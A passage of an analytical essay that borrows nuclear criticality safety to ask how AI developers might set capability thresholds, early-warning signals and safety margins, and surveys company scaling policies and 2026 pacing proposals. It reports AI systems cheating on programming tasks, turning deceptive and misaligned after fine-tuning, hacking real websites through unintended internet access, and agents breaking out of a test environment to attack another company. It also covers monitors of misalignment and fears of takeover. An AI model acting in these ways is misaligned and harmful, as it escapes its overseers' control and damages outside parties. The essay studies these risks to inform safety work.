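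Mowshowitz also points out that the losses of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the first stage, including the shift to models that reason before they answer. For most of that period, someone using loss to judge the distance to a threshold would have thought AI was hardly improving.

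The relationship between loss and ability also shifts over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a loss that was safe one year could belong to a much more capable model the next, and a limit based on loss would have to allow for this change.

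Comparisons between companies are harder still. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so the scales are not comparable. One company's code may be more repetitive than another's, and so easier to predict. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve as well, but a reader can compare only how steeply the two curves fall.

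A common test set would solve only part of the problem, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 225, their average losses per token are 0.9 and 1.0, a larger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this error.

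Another difficulty is that a model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even if it has not improved at anything else. Patel and Han avoided loss for this reason, since they were comparing models trained on different datasets. They scored the models on ten sets of test questions instead, although this made their results noisier.

### Which of these has a critical value?

Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of new abilities and is not derived from a theory of when people lose control. Nothing in the definition of loss singles out those values. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers learned that a loss of 0.76 was enough for major mathematical results only after a model had produced them. Capability indices have the same weakness, since a score of 149 is higher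 than 127 but no theory identifies any score as critical.

Only r, or a·r while people still do some of the research, has a critical value that follows from a model. That value is 1 for any software, just as k = 1 is critical for any pile. But r has been measured much less precisely than k. Neutron counts can place a pile within a fraction of a percent of criticality, while the top of the published range for r is nine times the bottom.

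Crossing a·r = 1 would also be different from losing control. The equation describes how fast software improves, not what AI systems try to do or whether people can stop them. Just above the threshold, progress accelerates slowly. At r = 1.2, with AI doing all the research, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the previous one, and people could still interrupt it by turning off the chips. Below the threshold, AI can keep improving until it is very capable, and people could lose control of it without any explosion. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, therefore wants to track both how much of the model-building work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI systems.

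Delayed neutrons suggest why the two events might still be connected. They make a reactor controllable just above k = 1 because the reaction can't grow without them, which slows its growth. Human decisions may slow AI research in a similar way. If people take a week to review each new model before it can help build the next, every round of improvement takes at least a week, whatever the value of r. A company that dropped the review would leave r unchanged but remove the delay that gave people time to react. Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

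## Do AI systems give any warning before they change abruptly?

No measure of AI progress has a critical value that theory ties to a loss of control. Climate scientists who cannot locate a tipping point look for slower recovery from disturbances. To do the same for AI, researchers have to decide what counts as a disturbance and as recovery.

Within a single training run, researchers can nudge a network's parameters and measure how long training takes to bring them back, or teach a model bad behaviour and count the examples it takes to undo it. In society, the disturbance could be an outage that leaves people without their AI tools, and recovery would mean performing as well without them as they once did. There is no obvious equivalent between generations of models, since a new model is a different system rather than the old one recovering. People who want a warning of abrupt changes between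 generations mostly extend trends in test scores.

### Sudden learning in small networks

The best-studied abrupt change in training is "grokking". A small network first memorises its training examples and gets new ones wrong. Long afterwards, it suddenly starts to get the new ones right. Xu (2026) explains in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that the usual measurements give no warning. A network with perfect scores on its training examples and poor scores on new ones may be about to grok or may never grok.

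Neel Nanda and others showed in 2023 that a network that groks makes hidden progress before its performance jumps. They defined internal "progress measures" that rise early, but could do so only after working out how a network that had already grokked computed its answers. Jesse Hoogland and others later divided training into stages using singular learning theory, which relates learning to the shape of the loss landscape (how a network's error varies with its parameters). They also identified the stages after training.

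Xu's signal, the commutator defect, can be measured without knowing the solution. It is the scaled distance between two copies of a network after they train on the same two small batches of examples in opposite orders. The order makes no difference where the loss landscape is flat, but the copies end up with different weights where it is strongly curved.

Xu tested this on networks that learned to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Of 13 runs, 12 grokked, and in 11 of those the defect rose detectably beforehand. On a second task, which involved tracking how deeply brackets are nested, the defect rose before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked. Changing the training to increase the defect made networks grok about 32% sooner on the first task and 50% sooner on the second, so the defect seems to be part of the cause.

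The time between warning and jump grew with the length of the run. For the command task, Xu fitted the formula

warning time = 0.149 × (time to grokking)^1.18

This cannot hold for long runs, because it would put the warning before the start of training for any run that takes more than about 39,000 steps to grok. Xu's slowest run took about 115,000 steps. Xu also scored the signal on finished runs, which is easier than forecasting.

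### A forecast made in advance

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) set a stricter test by publishing the forecasting rule before running the networks used to test it. The ability being forecast was induction, or continuing a pattern from earlier in the same text. For example, if "B" followed "A" earlier, the network predicts "B" the next time "A" appears. Language models acquire this ability abruptly, after forming a component that retrieves information about the previous token.

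Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting points. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The earlier component appeared a median of 975 steps beforehand, and its timing almost perfectly predicted which networks would acquire induction early or late. The training loss ranked the networks equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the change had already begun.

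Howe then used the rule to forecast a 300-step window in which the ability would appear in each of 20 new networks. It appeared inside the window in all 10 networks with a wider design and in 9 of the 10 that learned a different artificial language. Howe could also measure false alarms, using networks built so that they could never acquire induction, some because their training text contained no repetition and others because they had only one layer.

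Howe then looked for conditions that would break the rule. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, the component formed in all 10 networks that could not acquire induction, producing false alarms. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early change in behaviour. Halving the learning rate, which makes training take smaller steps, more than doubled the gap between signal and ability, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps would have failed. But the signal consistently came about 84% of the way to the ability, and a forecast based on that fraction succeeded in all five networks of a further test.

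The combined signal gave no false alarms in 33 networks that lacked the ability, but with so few networks, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. Another signal, which needed no knowledge of the task, had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning in experiments on grokking. It failed on new runs because it had mostly been detecting the experimenters' changes to the training.

This is good evidence that researchers can forecast some abrupt changes, but the forecast relies on knowing which component has to form first. The forecast resembles the freshwater-based AMOC indicator more than a rise in variance. Howe points out that nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that cause concern. A company also trains its largest model only once, with no copies in which the ability is blocked, so it could not measure false alarms in the same way.

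### Direct tests of slowing down

A few studies have looked directly for critical slowing down. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) trained networks of different widths on chorales (hymn settings) and timed how long each took to reach a given loss. The inverse of that time fell almost linearly as the networks became narrower. Extending the line to zero gives a critical width, below which a network would never reach that loss. This is the same procedure as plotting 1/M for a pile of uranium. A second set of chorales gave the same pattern with a slightly different critical width.

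*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) measured relaxation more directly, in a simple mathematical model and a small network. Its theory predicts that settling time is inversely proportional to distance from a critical boundary, as it is for neutrons near k = 1.

Other evidence is weaker. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) gives a formula that predicts the time left before grokking from a quantity that falls during training, and compares the pattern to critical slowing down. The formula explains about half of the variation across 10 starting points. It was also fitted only to runs that grokked, so it has the same selection problem as the climate records.

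*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) found that a language model's accuracy on individual problems jumped during training, and that the variance peaked at the jump. Some of that peak may result from how variance is calculated. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½ even if p rises smoothly. A peak at the jump would also come too late to be a warning.

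*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared six models of different sizes. At one billion parameters, the gradient (the slope of the loss, which drives learning) was 37% below its trend. The paper interprets this as critical slowing but attributes part of the dip to that model's architecture. A single low value among six models is also weak evidence.

A model's internal calculations may offer another measure of recovery. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examined 19 checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model's internal behaviour shifted abruptly between steps 256 and 512 of training. Afterwards its "contraction rate" was positive, which means small disturbances shrink as the model computes. The contraction rate is similar to a recovery rate, but the study places the shift only between two checkpoints, so it does not show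 whether anything changed gradually beforehand.

These experiments show that the mathematics of critical slowing down can apply to neural networks, mostly at thresholds for learning a task. None of them involved a loss of control. There is also reason to expect the usual indicators to work less well in larger training runs. As Fang and colleagues explain, these indicators assume small disturbances around a resting state, but a network's parameters keep moving during training.

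### Sudden misbehaviour after fine-tuning

Some abrupt changes are closer to what people fear. Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and others found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad, which acts as a control parameter (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for computer code. The researchers also tracked an internal feature they named "toxic persona", which is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. This feature had already risen substantially when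 5% of the examples were bad, while tests for misalignment still showed 0%.

The researchers found the feature by comparing the original model with versions they already knew were misaligned, so the signal would not have been available before the first case of misalignment. The feature also rose in a somewhat different case, a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model had become more deceptive, even though it scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

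Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's internal activity along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they calibrated a monitor on four datasets and then applied it to three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its coherent answers were misaligned.

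Across 468 checkpoints, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm at or before the checkpoint where behaviour crossed the 6% line. This count includes alarms raised at the crossing itself, so it partly measures detection rather than forecasting. The monitor may need recalibrating for a different model or training method. When the researchers updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set, the overall drift reached its full size within 10 steps and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

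*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterward. This could help developers find weak points before they fine-tune the model.

Frequent testing may be enough in some cases. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved a checkpoint every five steps while fine-tuning models to write insecure code. On average, the models had done 93% of their learning of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the performance. This stepwise approach with small steps works because ordinary tests can detect the misalignment and the developer still has the earlier checkpoint.

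Fine-tuning can also measure recovery directly. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned model almost back to normal by fine-tuning it on only 120 good examples. If the number of examples needed rose as models approached some threshold, that would be a form of critical slowing down.

However, this measure can reflect the training data more than the model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after just 40 safe examples, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model a second time.

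Rao and colleagues also checked an internal signature from earlier work, a sudden turn in the direction fine-tuning changes the model. It appeared at about step 200 of the first round of risky advice but not in the later rounds, and it did not consistently track misalignment. A signal from one training run can therefore be missing from the next, even when the model and the data are the same. This result does not refute the monitor of Nghiem and colleagues, which uses different measurements.

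### From one model to the next

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that this is partly an effect of how researchers score the models. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time will produce a correct answer about 3% of the time. At 90% per token the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%, so steady progress on single tokens looks like a jump in correct answers.

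This suggests that a smoother score could give earlier warning. The jump still matters, because some harms also depend on getting every step right. An attack that needs ten correct steps may be almost impossible for one model and routine for a later one. Rao and colleagues add that alignment has no smooth, well-calibrated score, so the same remedy is not available for misbehaviour.

Researchers have also tried to predict the abilities of larger models from smaller ones. Howe cites two 2024 papers that did this, one by fine-tuning. Such predictions can work while the larger model follows the same pattern as the smaller ones, but they may fail if training methods change.

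Extrapolating from earlier models' scores would not have predicted the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release publicly. On the company's capability index, its earlier models had followed a straight line that rose by about 13.6 points a year, based on a fit to eight models ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, a level the old trend would have reached about five months later. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the line.

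It was hard to tell from one model whether the trend had changed. Anthropic calculated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the faster growth began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, though the second estimate covers only two months. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research but gave no details. In October, METR assessed more models and found a factor close to the lower estimate. The jump therefore looks more like part of a lasting acceleration than an outlier, though nobody could have established that in April.

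Epoch AI found an earlier bend in its own index, where the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Researchers could identify that bend only once enough later models existed. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157, which is wider than the gap between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's old trend, though the two indices are not directly comparable.

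Statistical indicators such as variance need far more data than this. Suppose the variance of models' scores around their trend doubled. Even if the errors were independent, a researcher would need about 25 models before the change and 25 after it for the doubling to be significant at the 5% level. With only four models before and four after, the variance would have to rise more than ninefold. There have been only a few dozen leading models, and they differ in size, training and developer. Testing the same models more often would not help much, because it would make each model's score more precise without adding more models.

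### Warning signs in society

The danger may also build up outside any one model. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI has spread false information, weakened digital security, expanded surveillance and put many people out of work. No single problem threatens civilisation, but each makes the others harder to contain. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people do not trust official information, and governments fail to coordinate a response.

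In terms of the ball and valley, the smaller disruptions make the valley shallower and the cyberattack pushes the ball out of it. Measuring how quickly institutions recover from ordinary shocks could in principle reveal the growing vulnerability, but not when the final shock would come. Kasirzadeh sets no values for the critical thresholds and leaves open which signals would show that society is near the point where stabilising forces can no longer contain an escalating crisis. The paper proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how such a collapse could happen but provides no data on whether one is approaching.

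Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do put a number on one possible threshold, in the loss of human skills. Their model describes human ability, H, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which requires practice and is faster for people who already have some skill. The second represents forgetting, which increases with delegation. A small constant, ε, lets people with almost no skill relearn slowly. In a second equation, delegation grows when AI's ability, K, exceeds that of humans, and is also subject to social pressure to do what others do.

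In simulations of 100 people, average human ability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85. Once skills have collapsed in the model, removing the AI hardly helps, because people have too little skill left to learn from. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised average ability at K = 0.90 from 0.16 to 0.31.

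Park and colleagues suggest watching measures of skill for critical slowing down. In their own equations, when people are fully skilled and delegate almost nothing, a small rise in delegation dies away at the rate γ(1 − K), where γ is how readily people switch to better tools. This rate falls linearly as K rises and reaches zero at K = 1. But the simulated collapse comes at about K = 0.85, because random variation pushes people out of the skilled state while that state is still stable. Someone who extrapolated the recovery rate to zero would therefore expect the collapse later than it comes.

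The evidence behind the model is about how fast skills decay. In one study, students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17% lower than others on exams without it. In another, doctors found 21% fewer precancerous growths, in relative terms, when they lost the AI assistance they had used for 12 weeks. Park and colleagues chose a decay rate to match each result, so the match does not test the model.

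Park and colleagues also fitted the model to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It explained 95% of the variation with three parameters, but it used internet adoption as a proxy for AI use, and other changes in schools or society could have caused the same decline. The researchers say current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. They estimate from exam and benchmark scores that GPT-4 had reached K = 0.86 by March 2023, but they treat such estimates as upper bounds.

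National averages might miss a real threshold. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes that each person's unaided ability holds up until they have delegated a certain amount, then drops sharply. If that amount differs from person to person, the average falls smoothly and looks like ordinary forgetting. A test would have to follow the same people over time and measure how well they work and how quickly they readjust when the AI is switched off. If their skills declined linearly at every level of delegation, the threshold theory would be wrong.

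## How wide would a safety margin for AI have to be?

Nuclear engineers start from k = 1, subtract an allowance for each known error, and then subtract a further margin for errors nobody has found. An AI developer could try the same method, starting from the lowest level of ability at which a loss of control might be permanent.

### An illustrative sum

Suppose researchers score an AI's ability on a single scale and think the threshold beyond which recovery is impossible lies between 100 and 200 (these numbers are invented). They start from 100, the cautious end of the range.

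| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Cautious end of the assumed range | 100 |
| Measurement error | −4 |
| Ability that tests fail to draw out, and gains added after testing | −8 |
| Largest jump between tests | −10 |
| Growth while developers prepare safeguards | −6 |
| Limit | 72 |

A model that scores exactly 72 passes, though its true ability could be as high as 84. The next model may be 10 points better, which would bring its true ability to 94. Its score exceeds the limit, and the developer starts work on safeguards. By the time they are ready, ability has grown another 6 points, to 100.

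Measurement error comes partly from chance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes testing Astra, a model with very strong hacking skills, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in browser software. With so few tasks, a model whose long-run success rate is 50% can easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%. Astra also scored 100% on an older benchmark, which therefore can't show the upper limit of its ability. Indices that combine many tests are more precise. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-5.2, for example, is about plus or minus four points.

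Tests can also miss abilities a model already has. OpenAI ran some of Astra's tests with the special access it gives to people who defend computer systems. Testing the version for ordinary users might have made the model look weaker than it was. Models also improve after testing, when developers or users give them better tools or instructions. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques and estimated that most of them improved performance on a relevant benchmark at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

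The size of the largest jump depends on what researchers measure. Claude Mythos Preview reached a level on Anthropic's index that the old trend would have reached about five months later. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August report, describes a later internal model that was only 1.5 points ahead on the same index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, that model scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A safety margin based on the index would have allowed for a small jump, but the jump in research ability was large.

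The next jump could also be larger than any so far. If jumps varied at random and nothing else changed, the chance of a new record after n jumps would be 1/(n + 1), or 10% after nine. Faster progress raises that chance.

Faster progress also widens the allowance needed for the time it takes to prepare safeguards. Anthropic's index used to rise by about 13.6 points a year and has recently risen about 1.9 times as fast. Over three months of preparation, ability would grow by 3.4 points at the old rate and 6.5 at the new one.

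Of the four allowances, only measurement error is random. The other three all raise ability, so developers have to add them in full. Engineers often combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, because such errors partly cancel. Using that method here would make the allowance too small, at 14.7, and the limit too high, at about 85. Developers can shrink the allowance for jumps by testing a model partway through training.

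The sum still lacks an administrative margin for errors that nobody has identified. AI companies make such errors too. Mowshowitz notes that during one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records, prompted by the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, in which AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. To choose a margin, AI developers have no record comparable to the decades of known mistakes in computer codes that nuclear regulators can use.

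### When the starting point is a guess

Physicists know that criticality occurs at k = 1, but the assumed threshold of 100 in the AI example is an opinion. If the true threshold is 60, a model that scores 72 can pass the test despite already being over the threshold.

The cautious end of an estimated range can change, as it did in the climate estimates. A limit 28% below the low end of the 2008 ranges for the Atlantic circulation and the West Antarctic ice sheet, as in the example, would have been about 2.5 °C of warming. By 2022, the revised ranges for both included that temperature.

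Together, the allowances ensure that a model that scores 72 ends up no higher than 100, but the threshold may lie below 100. If researchers are 90% sure that it doesn't, developers who use the whole margin accept a 10% risk of crossing it, and if researchers are only 50% sure, the risk is 50%. More accurate tests would not reduce this risk. Even a perfect test would only remove the first allowance and raise the limit from 72 to 76. Reducing the risk requires either a starting point below 100 or better knowledge of the threshold.

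### Starting from acceptable risk

Developers could instead start from the level of risk people will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, from a risk threshold, which states how likely a given harm is allowed to be. In the United States, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

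These figures are far stricter than the example. If researchers are 90% sure that the threshold lies above 100, the remaining 10% chance is a thousand times the British limit. That limit, however, applies to one person's risk of death each year, whereas a loss of control would affect everyone. To meet such a standard, the starting point would have to be so low that almost nobody thought the threshold could be below it.

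Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they are defined directly by what society wants to avoid. They also make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing its results. But the risk is hard to estimate. If an event has never happened in n years, the record alone can show with 95% confidence only that its yearly probability is below about 3/n. Establishing a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year this way would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Aviation engineers avoid this problem by combining the failure rates of parts they have tested separately, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for a loss of control over AI.

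A strict risk limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate. For AI, this method requires a model of how particular abilities lead to harm. That model is easier to build for a cyberattack, where the steps are known, than for an unrecoverable loss of control.

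*Responsible Scaling* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tentatively suggested a buffer that sets each threshold at a hundredth of the risk of the next. If a company set one threshold at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the previous one would be at 1 in a million. Both figures refer to the risk before safeguards. The rule is simple, but a company would need to estimate very small risks accurately to know whether it had crossed a threshold.

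### Safety buffers in company policies

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. It compared writing rules for systems that did not yet exist to "building the airplane while flying it". It required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), and at least every three months. It also set a safety buffer of about sixfold between the level that triggered action and the dangerous level.

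On this scale, allowances multiply rather than add. In the worst case, one model falls just short of the trigger and the company does not test again until effective compute has grown fourfold. Dividing the sixfold buffer by four leaves a factor of 1.5 for measurement error, abilities the tests missed and later gains. By Davidson's estimate, a single improvement in tools or instructions could be worth more than that. The buffer was therefore narrow, although the three-monthly tests would have caught some of these gains.

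Anthropic's safety margin did not have to cover growth in a model's capabilities while the company prepared safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A company that keeps such a promise can leave this growth out of its margin.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the changes would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the earlier versions showed that the company often could not tell when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. The current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), centres on a safety roadmap, risk reports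 and outside review, and discusses the AI Safety Levels in an appendix. Anthropic still defines thresholds of dangerous ability, but without the promise to pause, its models' abilities can keep growing while it prepares safeguards.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. It also sets alert thresholds, which are lower scores meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In the first version, published in 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. An alert threshold has to be far enough below the critical level to cover the largest jump in capability between tests, so tests spaced further apart require a lower one.

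OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. The High level gives some early warning of the Critical level. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by August it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The two levels were therefore only about six months of progress apart.

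### When a test cannot settle the matter

A capability test can have an unclear result. In criticality safety, uncertainty counts against the company, so a tank that might be over the limit fails its safety assessment.

AI companies have sometimes followed the same principle. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. That year, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

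The clearest case is Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not "rule out" that the model had Critical ability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, after the model broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of a well-protected operating system in expert-led tests. If the company had waited for proof, it would have applied the stricter rules more than three weeks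 later.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule that OpenAI uses for individual alerts. When monitoring reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

These precautions may still have come late. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident in July might already have crossed the Critical threshold, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The company later found that the safeguards on its released products would probably have prevented the incident. Its controls on research were weaker, even though a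 model can do harm before it is released.

Anthropic now handles unclear results mainly through written argument. In its August risk report, the company rated the risk from its models as low, while METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also reworded its thresholds, and Mowshowitz thinks the new one for biological weapons is narrower because it covers only models that replace scarce human experts. He expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have both made good decisions so far, but he wants them to honour thresholds even when doing so seems unnecessary, since that is the purpose of committing in advance.

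A nuclear company cannot relax its limit in this way, because the regulator has to approve the margin. An AI company can remove a margin without breaking any rule if it writes its own threshold, runs its own tests and decides what an unclear result means.

### Proposals for joint limits

A company that keeps a wide margin may fall behind rivals that do not. Three proposals in 2026 were meant to address this by slowing several companies together.

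The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* called for help in developing the means to slow AI development, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace it deliberately. Nolan reports that the statement did not call on any company to slow down. Its signatories included the heads of safety or science at several competing companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of them wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

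Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

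Limiting the speed of AI progress does not require knowing where the threshold is. It works well if the danger comes from abilities growing faster than safeguards, as in rate-induced tipping, where the same change would have been harmless if it had happened more slowly. If the threshold is at a fixed level, slower progress only delays the crossing, and the delay helps only if people use it. For this reason, Amodei thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

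In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait gives people time to respond, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. But people loading a reactor wait longer as they approach criticality, while the 14-day wait is fixed. It may also be too short to reveal a problem that develops over months.

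OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the proposal closest to the stepwise loading of a reactor. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

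Without an estimate of the threshold, AI companies cannot follow Sandia's rule of going halfway to the projected critical point. Suppose they treated a pretraining loss of 0.68, the lower end of the range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities, as the critical point. Starting from 0.76, the rule would allow a model at 0.72, which they would reach in about three months at the recent rate of progress. They would then stop and test before going to 0.70. But nobody has a reason to think that people would lose control at 0.68, and testing at 0.72 would not provide one. The Sandia class, by contrast, got a better estimate of the critical load from the neutron count after nearly every step.

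Altman and Brockman would instead base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, which companies can check without knowing the distance to a threshold. Reactor teams similarly need working detectors to continue safely. But people may be able to monitor a model without being able to stop it, so monitoring is only part of what makes a step safe.

OpenAI provided an example of stepwise development in August. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, then held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. It restarted a large run on 28 August under new safety requirements. Testing on a smaller scale first resembles taking a neutron count before adding more fuel. OpenAI did not publish how much larger the held-back run was or what results would have led it to cancel the run, so outsiders cannot tell whether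 the step was small.

Reactor teams can also withdraw fuel. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted access to it, which is a fair equivalent. This works only while the company controls every copy, because nobody can undo the theft of a model or the publication of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

### Is a nuclear-style margin worth its cost?

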